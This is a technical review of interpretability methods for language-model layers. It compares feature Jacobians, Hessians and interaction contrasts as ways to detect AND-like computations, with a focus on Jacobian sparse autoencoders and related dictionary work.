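# Sparse Jacobians and Hessians between features, and whether they reveal AND-like computation

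## Features, derivatives and what computing an AND means

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Its most common tools rewrite the numbers inside a network as a list of features that a person can often name, such as French text, a dog or the colour red. A smaller body of work measures how the features before a layer combine into the features after it, and some of its methods are designed to find features with few connections. Most of these measures use the matrix of first derivatives (the Jacobian) or the array of second derivatives (the Hessian). It is not yet known whether either one identifies computations in which an output needs two things at once, as the output of an AND gate does.

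### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer reads these vectors and changes them. The numbers are the network's activations, and a single entry of the vector rarely has a clean meaning. Most interpretability work therefore assumes that the meaning lies in directions. In the notation of Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, an activation vector x is a weighted sum

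x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where vᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i and the coefficient aᵢ gives the strength of that feature on the present input. Most coefficients are zero at any one time. This sparsity lets a network hold more features than its vectors have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The price is interference: the directions overlap, so a reading along one of them picks up a little of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest case, two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a nonlinear reader recovers both almost completely, while every linear reader leaves at least half of each one's variance unexplained.

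Nobody hands the researcher the directions, so a second network has to learn them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) consists of an encoder, which turns x into a long list of feature coefficients z, and a decoder, which adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild x. Its learned features also go by the name of latents. Early versions kept z sparse with a penalty on large coefficients, which also shrank the ones that ought to stay large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the TopK rule instead: keep the k largest scores and set the rest to zero. With k = 2, the scores (0.2, 3.1, 0.9, 2.4) become (0, 3.1, 0, 2.4). Their encoder and decoder are

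z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b,

and training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. It was far from a perfect copy: when they put the reconstructions in place of the real activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Any account of how features interact starts with that gap already in it.

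The layer that matters most here is the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), the part of a transformer block that processes each token position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. An MLP layer computes

y = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number by itself. The plainest choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero; many language models use a smoothed relative of it named GELU. Without φ, the two matrices would collapse into one and every output would be a plain weighted sum of inputs. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) accordingly places the origin of feature interactions at the hidden units with nonlinear activation functions.

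### What a list of active features leaves out

Suppose one SAE describes the vectors that enter an MLP layer and another describes the vectors that leave it, each with k = 32. Each token then has 32 active input features and 32 active output features, with 1,024 possible dependencies between them. Knowing which features are active does not show which of those dependencies are real. For example, if "red" and "square" are active in the input and a feature labelled "red square" is active in the output, the layer may have copied "red" through and ignored the rest, it may have added the two coefficients, or it may produce the output only when both inputs are present. More examples help only if they include cases that distinguish these possibilities, such as something red that is not square, and even then they give only correlations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes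 the general limitation that dictionary methods decompose the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) adds a case where labels fail too, since a feature can have a precise role in steering attention without matching any recognisable token.

### The binding problem

Some facts about the world exist only as combinations of features. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, use the standard example of two pictures, one showing a red square and a blue circle, the other a blue square and a red circle. The features "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" are active in both, so a network can distinguish the pictures only if something in it responds to how the colors and shapes are paired. This is the binding problem, which has a long history in neural-network research.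 *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) illustrates it with a square and a triangle, one at the top and one at the bottom. Wattenberg and Viégas make the same point about sums of vectors, where adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is sitting on the other.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction formally. The feature code of a scene records which features are present. The object code records which objects are present, where each object is a particular set of features. The two pictures have the same feature code but different object codes. Binding information is the information a network's activations carry about the object code, and one can subtract the part that the feature code already supplies.

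Computing "red AND square" from the feature list does not distinguish the two pictures, because both contain red and square, so the AND is true for both. Each of Huang and colleagues' test images held 18 of the 64 possible objects, all from the 36 combinations of that image's six colours and six shapes. AND gates applied to the feature list would mark all 36 combinations as present, which is correct for 46 of the 64 possible objects (71.9%), the same score as always answering "absent". An AND gate helps with binding only where its inputs already belong to one object, for instance at a patch of the image that contains only the red square.

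Huang and colleagues' measurements on DINOv2-Large, a vision model, fit that reasoning. They trained probes, small models that try to read a property off the activations. From the single vector in which the model summarises an image, a linear probe recovered 0.8% of the binding information that goes beyond the feature code, a quadratic probe 37.9% and a deep network 42.4%. Multiplying activations was thus enough to recover most of what the deep network recovered. A restricted quadratic probe, which takes the product of a colour reading and a shape reading, recovered only 2.4 bits less than the unrestricted one. From the full set of patch vectors, a probe that first picked out the relevant patches recovered 94.1%. But the probe does the multiplication in this experiment, and Huang and colleagues caution that their method measures what can be decoded, which may differ from what the model uses.

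"Binding" can mean two different things, and a network could do either without the other. One is detection: a unit or direction becomes active for "red AND square". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies the extreme case, a circuit with one AND output for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of m inputs. As Shi and colleagues describe it, each ReLU neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and a bias of −1, so it becomes active once two of its inputs are on. The output for a given pair is an average over the neurons to which both members connect. They also report that suitable random layers, without training, make every pairwise AND readable to someone who knows the weights. Finding a readable "red AND square" is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

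The other need is a record of which colour goes with which object, and this doesn't require a combination detector. Wattenberg and Viégas show that such a record can be built by addition, storing the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices. What went through A stays distinguishable from what went through B, so (x, y) and (y, x) get different codes without x and y being multiplied together. Assouel and colleagues found a related record in Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model. It binds features to objects through position indices whose content is unrelated to colour or shape. One group of attention heads works out an object's index, and later heads use it to fetch that object's features. When the researchers swapped the indices of two objects in the layers where the fetching happens, the model reported the other object's colour, with an efficacy of 93% to 99%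 depending on the pair. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) lists further alternatives to combination detectors, including explicit tags and connections whose strength changes from moment to moment.

A record also keeps colour and shape separable, which helps with tasks like the one in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), where an observer notices that two objects have the same shape but different colours. A single "red square" unit gives no obvious way to make that comparison. Reading a record back involves products, since attention multiplies queries by keys, but those products lie outside the MLP layer. So a search for ANDs in MLP layers could find none in a network that binds colour and shape well.

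### Three ways to measure a dependence

Write s for the coefficients of the input features and t for those of the output features. Decoding s into an activation vector, running the MLP layer and encoding the result gives t as a function of s. The feature Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives

Jᵢⱼ = ∂tᵢ/∂sⱼ,

taken at one particular input. If feature j grows by a small amount ε, output i changes by about Jᵢⱼ·ε. A layer has computational sparsity when each output feature depends on few input features, and a Jacobian with few large entries is a natural sign of it. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, who train dictionaries to have such Jacobians, point out that the sign is local. An entry near zero means that a small change has no effect, and a large change might still have one. A sparse set of real dependencies guarantees a sparse Jacobian; the reverse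 does not hold.

The feature Hessian holds the second derivatives

Hᵢⱼₖ = ∂²tᵢ/∂sⱼ∂sₖ.

When j and k are the same feature, the entry describes how that feature's effect on output i changes as the feature grows. When they differ, the entry is a mixed second derivative, the rate at which the effect of feature j on output i changes as feature k changes. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, every mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. The mixed derivative is therefore an obvious candidate for a definition of interaction. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition, and *H-Sets* (2026) counts two features as interacting when the entry exceeds a chosen threshold. Integrated Hessians, used in *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020), add up the mixed derivatives along a path between two inputs.

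The interaction contrast needs no derivatives. It takes the output f at four points, with each of two features either off (0) or on (1):

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The contrast is the part of the two features' joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) explains how it relates to the Hessian. The first feature's effect is f(1,1) − f(0,1) when the other feature is on and f(1,0) − f(0,0) when it is off. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the contrast. Over very small steps, the contrast divided by both step lengths approximates the mixed second derivative. Over large steps, the contrast is zero exactly when a plane passes through all four values.

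The measures differ considerably in how much computation they need. With 32 active input features and 32 active output features, a Jacobian has 1,024 relevant entries, and a Hessian has 32 times as many before accounting for symmetry. Computing the contrast for every pair of active inputs, with the other features left unchanged, takes 529 runs of the layer per token: one on the full input, 32 with one feature removed and 496 with two removed.

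### One gate worked through

Take two input features with coefficients a and b, and a single neuron that computes

g(a,b) = ReLU(2a + 2b − 3).

The number inside the ReLU is −3 when both features are off, −1 when one is on and 1 when both are. The outputs are therefore 0, 0, 0 and 1, as in an AND gate, and the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The output is flat where the number inside is negative, so the Jacobian there is (0, 0). Where the number is positive, the output equals 2a + 2b − 3 and the Jacobian is (2, 2). Both pieces are linear, so their second derivatives are zero. The table compares the gate with a plain sum and a product, listing the slope for a first and then b.

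| Point (a, b) | g = ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) | 2a + 2b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, slopes (0, 0) | 0, slopes (2, 2) | 0, slopes (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0, slopes (0, 0) | 2, slopes (2, 2) | 0, slopes (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0, slopes (0, 0) | 2, slopes (2, 2) | 0, slopes (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1, slopes (2, 2) | 4, slopes (2, 2) | 1, slopes (1, 1) |
| Mixed second derivative at these points | 0 | 0 | 1 |
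| Interaction contrast | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gate computes an AND and the sum has no interaction, but they have the same Jacobian and the same Hessian at (1,1), where both features are present and an interpreter would most likely look. A single Jacobian is therefore not enough to tell them apart. Comparing Jacobians at different inputs would distinguish them, because the gate's slopes drop to zero at (1,0) while the sum's slopes stay at 2.

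Because its contrast is 1, g must contain an interaction, which lies on the crease where 2a + 2b = 3. Along the edge of the square where b = 1, the output is zero until a reaches one half and then climbs with slope 2. Along the edge where b = 0, it stays at zero. The slope with respect to a therefore depends on b, but it changes only by a jump at the crease, which misses all four corners. Torop and colleagues state more generally that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere. The threshold of 3 is convenient because it keeps the crease away from the corners. The neuron from the all-pairs construction, ReLU(a + b − 1), has the same corner values, but its crease runs through (1,0) and (0,1), where the derivatives do not exist.

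Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, gives a mixed second derivative of about 0.97 at (1,1) and a contrast of about 1.16. But the derivative is also about 0.97 at (1,0), where the gate is shut, and it approaches zero when the weights are large enough to put the corners far from the bend. For such a neuron, the Hessian at a point mostly reflects how close that point is to the bend.

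The product ab avoids these problems. Its mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the point of measurement doesn't matter, and the contrast agrees with the derivative. The product is also a stricter AND than the gate g when coefficients can exceed 1, as they do in real dictionaries. Farnik and colleagues report a median coefficient of 2.5 for their input features. At a = 2 and b = 0, g is 1 even though only one feature is active, while the product is 0.

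AND has a contrast of 1 and OR has a contrast of −1, but a + b + ab also has a contrast of 1, even though it responds to either feature alone. Telling it apart from AND requires looking at the four values as well as their combination. The contrast also depends on which input values count as "off". Tsang and colleagues use ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as an example of a function that no sum of one-feature functions can match. That is true when the inputs can be negative, but when both inputs are between 0 and 1, the function equals x₁ + x₂ and its contrast is zero.

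Approaches to feature interactions differ in which of these quantities they measure and, if they train a dictionary, which one they make sparse. At (1,1), a penalty on the absolute entries of the Jacobian is 4 for both the gate and the sum, while a penalty on the Hessian is 0 for both. A penalty on the contrast is nonzero only for the gate, so it pushes training away from the conjunctions an interpreter may be hoping to find. The choice of penalty depends on whether a dictionary should have few dependencies of any kind, few interactions, or interactions that are few but strong.

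## The case for sparse first derivatives: Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik and colleagues argue for sparse Jacobians by comparing two Python functions, one with five arguments and one with 32,000. A programmer can work out what the first one does, but the second is nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument has a clear name. The larger number is realistic, since an SAE with 32 features for each of 1,000 activation dimensions has 32,000 features. Turning a network into something like readable source code therefore requires both good feature labels and output features that each depend on few input features. Farnik and colleagues regard this sparsity as a likely prerequisite for interpretability. It could hardly be sufficient, because a function of five arguments can still be very complicated.

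Older methods for finding a small set of connections start with a task. A researcher picks some prompts and a score, such as how often the model answers correctly, then removes or replaces parts of the network and keeps the parts that affect the score. These methods can only explain behaviour that somebody thought to test, and nobody can go through every task a language model performs by hand. Farnik and colleagues therefore want a method that runs on ordinary text and needs no task.

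The paper on Jacobian sparse autoencoders also distinguishes their aim from that of transcoders, another dictionary method for MLP layers. A transcoder is a much wider MLP that imitates the original layer with only a few hidden units active at a time. Each unit shows that the layer does something related to a concept. But a transcoder's inputs and outputs are ordinary activation vectors, so it doesn't directly show which input features produced which output features.

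### Two earlier attempts

The simplest approach is to train the dictionaries first and look for connections afterwards. Interpretability researchers tried this in 2023 on Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters. They placed one SAE on each side of an MLP layer and fitted a matrix that predicts the output coefficients from the input coefficients, with a penalty on large weights. Some rows of the matrix were easy to interpret. One output feature was roughly 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old" and 0.10 times one for "young", which works as a weighted OR. Another was a feature for "said" minus a feature for "said" after a quotation, which leaves the cases of "said" with no quotation before them.

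Depending on the layer, a linear map predicted between 78% and 99% of the output features with almost the same error as a small neural network, although the cutoff for "almost" was arbitrary. However, the weights are only correlational, because nothing passes through the real MLP layer during the fit. A weight of 0.26 shows that the "former" feature predicts the output feature, but doesn't show whether the layer uses it. The fit also leaves the dictionaries unchanged, so if their features divide up the activations in a way that doesn't match the layer's computation, there may be no sparse matrix to find.

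*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems by using the network's derivatives to choose the features. The method builds on the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into pairs of directions, one input and one output, such that a change along an input direction moves the output only along its partner. Applied to the Jacobian at a single input, this gives the sparsest connections possible, with one input direction for each output direction. But the Jacobian changes from input to input, and an interpreter needs one set of directions that works for all inputs.

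The Local Interaction Basis uses a single set of features for all inputs, chosen as a compromise between them. It first finds the principal components of a layer's activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the others to equal variance. It then computes the Jacobian to the next layer at every data point, stacks all the rows into one tall matrix and takes that matrix's singular directions as the features. This step also removes directions that have no effect on the next layer. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not proved that this choice gives the sparsest interactions over a whole dataset.

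To test it, they removed the weakest connections for as long as the network kept its performance, then compared the number left with the number needed using plain principal components. On small networks that classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new basis needed fewer connections at every layer in all five networks they trained. About 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough. One direction in each layer separated animals from vehicles, and setting that direction to the right value for each picture raised one network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. On a small transformer trained to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, the basis needed fewer connections across attention in all five runs, but across the MLP in only three.

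The method did not achieve its goal on language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the connections with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they call a relatively large increase. The new basis did slightly better in most MLP layers, but the results were noisy. Its features were no easier to interpret than principal components, and the remaining connections were still too dense to make sense of. The gains were more consistent on a model with a million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method makes a wrong assumption about language models. A basis can't have more features than the activation has dimensions, which rules out superposition, whereas an SAE can.

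### Training two dictionaries together

Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs) let training search for features that have few connections. The method trains two TopK SAEs at once, one on the vector x that enters an MLP layer and one on the vector y that leaves it. Between the two lists of coefficients lies the function

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k,

which one reads from right to left: the TopK rule τ_k, the first SAE's decoder d_x, the MLP layer f and the second SAE's encoder e_y. The feature Jacobian J holds the first derivatives of f_s. The training loss is

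L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|,

where MSE is the mean squared error of each reconstruction and λ sets the weight of the last term. That term is an L1 penalty, a sum of absolute values. With λ = 0, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs that have nothing to do with each other.

This training changes only the dictionaries, not the language model, so the penalty selects features between which the existing layer has fewer or weaker dependencies. Suppose an output feature responds with slope 1 to one direction in the input. A dictionary with a feature along that direction has a single Jacobian entry of 1. A dictionary with two perpendicular features, each at 45 degrees to that direction, has two entries of about 0.71, which sum to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the first dictionary, although the layer computes the same thing in both cases.

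Doubling every input coefficient and halving the decoder directions lowers the penalty without making anything sparser, because the reconstruction stays the same while every derivative halves. Farnik and colleagues rescale the decoder directions to length one after each training step. This is common practice with SAEs, and here it also prevents the penalty from being lowered in this way.

In their initial version, Farnik and colleagues fed the first SAE's reconstruction x̂ into the MLP layer and trained the second SAE on the layer's output. Training was unstable because each change in the first SAE changed the second SAE's training data, and early on, when the first SAE could not yet reconstruct anything, the second had nothing meaningful to learn from. The instability also fed back into the first SAE through the Jacobian term. In the final version, the true activation x goes into the MLP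 layer, so both SAEs learn from vectors that occur in the unmodified model. They consider this more faithful to the model as well as more stable. A small mismatch remains, because f_s describes how the layer acts on a reconstruction, while the second SAE learns from the layer's output on the real input. How much this matters depends on how good the reconstruction is.

### Making the Jacobian small enough to compute

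The obvious obstacle is the size of the Jacobians. With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a training batch, they have about a trillion entries in total, which would have to be computed at every training step. The TopK rule removes almost all of this work. Only k output features are active on a given token, and the others stay at zero under a small change in the input, so their derivatives are zero. Derivatives with respect to inactive input features are also zero, because f_s begins with a TopK step. This step leaves the coefficients unchanged, since at most k of them are nonzero already. At most k × k entries per token can therefore be nonzero, which for k = 32 means 1,024 instead of about a billion.

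Two ordinary TopK SAEs already limit each output feature to 32 active inputs on any one token, so in practice the Jacobian penalty shortens a list of 32 inputs rather than the 32,000 in the earlier comparison. Restricting the Jacobian to active features also hides some dependencies by definition. If an output feature is present only because another feature is absent, as with "said" without a quotation, the absent feature's derivative in f_s is zero, so the Jacobian does not show its role.

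For the remaining entries, Farnik and colleagues derive a formula by hand:

J_active = E W₂ Φ W₁ D.

D contains the decoder directions of the k active input features, and E the encoder rows of the k active output features. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP layer's weight matrices, and Φ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation function at each hidden unit. Written out for one pair of features, the formula is a sum over hidden units:

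Jᵢⱼ = Σₗ (how strongly unit l writes to output feature i) × (slope of unit l) × (how strongly input feature j drives unit l).

Suppose feature j drives two hidden units with strengths 1.2 and 2, the units' slopes are 1 and 0.1, and they write to output feature i with strengths 0.5 and −0.3. The Jacobian entry is 0.5 × 1 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.54. For a given pair of dictionaries, only the slopes vary from token to token. If the second unit's slope rose to 1, its contribution would be −0.6 and the entry would be zero. Feature j would still drive both units, but their effects on the output would cancel. A near-zero entry can therefore mean that two paths cancel at this token, and they may not cancel on another token where one of the units switches off.

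The formula needs three matrix multiplications and some fast elementwise steps, whereas automatic differentiation would need k backward passes through the layer. Farnik and colleagues trained ten JSAE pairs and ten ordinary SAEs on Pythia-70M, each on 100 million tokens with one consumer graphics card. A JSAE pair took 72 minutes on average and a single ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs trained one after the other would take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian term added about a tenth to the training time.

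### What the penalty achieved in the Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues ran their main experiments on three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained the dictionaries on 300 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, and kept k = 32 features active on each side. The dictionary for the largest model had 64 features per activation dimension.

The method does not produce exact zeros among the 1,024 active entries, so the researchers counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01. Over 10 million tokens from a different text collection, C4, JSAEs had far fewer entries above the thresholds than ordinary SAEs. This count would also fall if every entry shrank by the same factor, which would not make the Jacobian any sparser, so the researchers also compared different norms of the matrix. Norms that reflect all the entries fell, while norms dominated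 by the few largest entries stayed roughly constant. The Jacobian had shrunk a little, but most of the change came from its magnitude being concentrated in fewer large entries.

The Jacobian entries vary widely in size. For layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter model, Farnik and colleagues averaged the absolute value of each feature pair's entry over the tokens where both features were active. The median pair had an average of 0.0007. Among the strongest pairs, single entries reached about 0.4. One of these pairs consists of two features that both respond just before the "'t" of words such as "didn't".

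In the same data, the median pair was active together on only six tokens in 10,000 documents. This matters for the five-argument comparison because the sparsity measure is an average per token. An output feature could depend on four inputs in one text and four different ones in the next, so its Jacobian would be very sparse in both even though the feature depends on many inputs over the whole corpus. Having few dependencies per token helps explain a single prediction, but it doesn't guarantee a short description of what the feature does in general.

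Increasing Jacobian sparsity can reduce reconstruction quality. At small values of λ, the JSAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs, but above λ = 1 all the quality measures became worse. To balance sparsity against quality, Farnik and colleagues plotted the number of Jacobian entries above 0.01 against a score that compares the language model's loss with the reconstruction in place to its loss with the activation set to zero. The best λ for the 410-million-parameter model was about 0.5, where the Jacobian was much sparser and the loss only slightly worse. For the 70-million-parameter model it was about 1. With the same settings in every layer, quality was generally lower in the middle layers than in early and late ones, and Farnik and colleagues think each layer may need its own tuning.

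Almost all of the damage at high λ occurred in the output dictionary, and the paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that the formula for the Jacobian uses the input dictionary's decoder directions, which have a fixed length, but the output dictionary's encoder rows, whose length is unconstrained. Shortening the encoder rows shrinks every entry of the Jacobian at once, but it also makes the output coefficients too small to reconstruct y well.

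In an automatic test, JSAE features were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. One language model generates an explanation of a feature from text in which it is strongly active, and a scoring model uses the explanation to predict whether highlighted tokens in other text activate the feature. JSAEs and ordinary SAEs had similar scores on every odd-numbered layer of the largest model and on all layers of the smallest. Because the test scores features one at a time, it would not detect a false connection between two well-labelled features. Farnik and colleagues leave the systematic interpretation of connected pairs to future work.

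*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* gives two further reasons to trust the sparse Jacobians. Most of the sampled dependencies were close to linear, and the Jacobians were sparser in trained models than in models with random weights. Even without these, the experiments show that dictionaries of similar quality can differ greatly in how many strong first-order dependencies they have. Someone who trains two ordinary SAEs and finds dense connections between them therefore cannot conclude that the layer's computation is dense.

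### Beyond a single MLP layer

Farnik and colleagues list the method's main limits. It covers one MLP layer at a time, relies on TopK, and works with GPT-2-style layers, while most recent language models use gated ones. Later work has addressed some of these limits.

An MLP layer in a transformer does not act alone. A normalisation step rescales its input, and a skip connection adds the input back to the output. The result joins the residual stream, the running vector that passes from each block of the model to the next. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, extended the formula to this whole unit:

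J_active = E (I + W₂ Φ W₁ H) D,

where I is the identity matrix and H holds the slopes of the normalisation step. The new term E I D measures how far each output feature's encoder row overlaps with each input feature's direction. It is the same on every token on which both features are active, and it has few large entries when each output feature either matches one input feature or none. Across a skip connection, then, a dictionary can achieve much of its sparsity with pass-through features.

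The matrix H is diagonal only if normalisation treats each number separately. LayerNorm, the usual method, doesn't, because every output depends on the mean and variance of the whole vector. Fillingham and colleagues judged its Jacobian too computationally demanding for a training loop, so they fine-tuned their small model to use an elementwise replacement based on the tanh function. This may not have been necessary, because LayerNorm's derivative at one position is a diagonal matrix plus two simple corrections, and one can multiply it into the k decoder directions without storing the full matrix.

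Attention layers are harder for JSAEs than MLP layers because attention connects every token to the tokens before it. For GPT-2 small with 1,024 tokens, Fillingham and colleagues estimate that the full Jacobian of an attention layer has about 600 billion entries, or 2.25 terabytes, and they conclude that JSAEs cannot train effectively across whole transformer blocks. Keeping only 32 active features at each position would reduce this to about a billion entries, still about a thousand times as many as for an MLP layer on the same text. Their benchmark compares JSAEs with ordinary SAEs only across MLP layers, where the advantage varied from layer to layer.

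Measuring such derivatives is much easier than training on them. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) computes them across whole blocks of small Pythia models, including attention, by holding every other token position fixed. The computation takes one directional derivative for each active input feature, but it leaves out any influence that travels from one token position to another. It uses existing public SAEs, so it measures how their features connect without training those connections to be sparse.

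Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, cover entire models by avoiding the Jacobian. At each layer, an encoder turns the activation into 32 active features, and a decoder uses them to predict the next layer's activation. The next layer's encoder converts this prediction into features, and training minimises the difference between those and the features of the real activation. Training starts at the last layer, which has to reproduce the model's output distribution, and moves back towards the input. On eight models, the largest being Gemma-2-2B, they report a closer match between neighbouring layers than other dictionary methods achieved. They caution that their measures of this match overlap with the training objective, and treat interventions on the features as the stronger evidence.

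This approach works for attention and gated layers because it finds connections without differentiating through those layers. However, it uses a simpler definition of a connection. Each later feature's predicted score is a weighted sum of the earlier layer's active coefficients plus a constant, with the same weights on every token. An AND of two earlier features could therefore arise only when TopK discards scores below the cutoff, unless the earlier encoder had already captured the combination as a single feature. A JSAE pair keeps the real MLP layer, including its nonlinearity, between its dictionaries.

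*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) also uses a Jacobian, in this case to choose which part of an activation to train a dictionary on. It averages the Jacobian from one layer to the model's final layer over 1,000 prompts, keeps the directions with the largest average effect (1,536 out of 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B), and trains a dictionary on the activation's projection onto them. On SAEBench, a standard set of tests, the projection alone, with no dictionary, made it easier to classify texts from a handful of coordinates. When the paper's new type of SAE was added, most of the improvement came from that SAE, and the projection helped mainly when few features were available. The projection also discards information that the model uses. When reconstructions replaced the real activations, the projected version recovered 89% to 94% of the model's performance as measured by loss, compared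 with 97% to 99% for the unprojected version.

The method has more in common with the Local Interaction Basis than with JSAEs. Both choose directions by their downstream effect, and neither trains for few connections between learned features. The Local Interaction Basis stacks the Jacobians from different inputs, so a direction counts if it has large effects of either sign. Noroozi and colleagues average the Jacobians across inputs first. A direction that raises an output in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half therefore has an average effect of zero, even if the model depends heavily on it. They acknowledge that a direction with little average effect may still matter in particular contexts. This is a concern for conjunctions, because the effect of one input to an AND depends on the other.

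Gated layers remain the most important gap for current models. In the common SwiGLU form, given in *Chaos in reason* (2026), the layer computes

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(g) ⊙ u), with g = W_gate x and u = W_up x,

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Farnik and colleagues expected the extension to be fairly easy, and the algebra supports them. The product rule gives

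J_active = E W_down [diag(SiLU′(g) ⊙ u) W_gate + diag(SiLU(g)) W_up] D,

which takes four large matrix multiplications instead of three. Neither they nor Fillingham and colleagues trained JSAEs on a gated layer, so it is unclear whether the Jacobians would be as sparse or as informative there. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, and a hidden unit outputs roughly the product of g and u. The effect of a feature that acts through u is then proportional to g, which other features control. The Jacobian gives the size of that effect at one token. To find out which features control it, one has to measure how the Jacobian changes as they change, and that requires second derivatives.

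## The case for second derivatives: Hessians and integrated Hessians

An AND of "red" and "square" makes the effect of "red" depend on whether "square" is present, and a mixed second derivative measures this dependence. Jacobians taken at many inputs also show that a feature's effect varies, but they don't directly show which other feature is responsible, whereas a Hessian has a separate entry for each pair of features.

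Leaving out such pairs can cause large errors. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tests this on an artificial system with 64 components and four planted effects: two ordinary ones, one pure interaction, and one pair in which either component can substitute for the other. Methods that fit one coefficient per component explained less than half of the variance in new responses. More data would not have helped, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent a product. A method that also fitted pairs recovered the planted response.

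Trained transformers contain strong interactions too, at least between attention heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from an altered prompt and records how the output changes. Patching can also run in reverse, with the original activation placed into a run on the altered prompt. The two results differ by the interaction contrast between that component and the rest of the model. When the prompts differed in a single word, both directions ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. In GPT-2's circuit for this task, heads that detect a repeated name had almost no effect by themselves and mattered only while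 other heads were active.

### Why one layer might compute many ANDs

The simplest way to compute ANDs uses one neuron per pair of features. A dictionary of 32,000 features has about 512 million pairs, far more than the number of neurons in any layer. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows that a much narrower layer is enough when inputs are sparse. Its construction randomly connects each of the m inputs to each of the d neurons with probability log²m/√d. Two given inputs then share about log⁴m neurons, and three share about log⁶m/√d. In a very wide layer, three inputs share far fewer neurons than two do, so a third active input disturbs only a small part of the average that gives the pair's AND.

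For m inputs, the necessary width grows only as a power of log m when each input has its own coordinate, roughly as √m when the inputs are themselves in superposition, and roughly as m^(2/3) for deep circuits with extra layers that clean up errors. These results are asymptotic, and the logarithmic factors are large in practice. For a million inputs, log⁴m is about 36,000, so the connection probability falls below 1 only in layers with more than 36,000 neurons.

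Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive sharper figures for a related case. Each AND has its own threshold unit, and all units read the same stored vector, in which features have random directions. A unit adds its readings of two features and switches on when the sum exceeds 3/2, the same point at which the gate g = ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) opens. If k of m features are active and k is small enough, the vector needs about 8k log m dimensions for every output to be correct with high probability. It needs 16k log m for the expected number of errors to approach zero, because the units share their readings and one rare bad reading causes many errors at once. The best choice of threshold lowers these figures to 2k log m and 4k log m.

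Their full formulas give roughly 5,000 to 7,100 dimensions for 32 active features out of 32,000. A layer with 1,000 dimensions therefore cannot make every pairwise AND reliable in this way, though it could compute some of them, or all of them with errors. According to Shi and colleagues, *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a more general limit, on the order of n²/log n Boolean functions for width n, under assumptions about depth and parameters. For a width of 4,096, that is about two million, ignoring constants.

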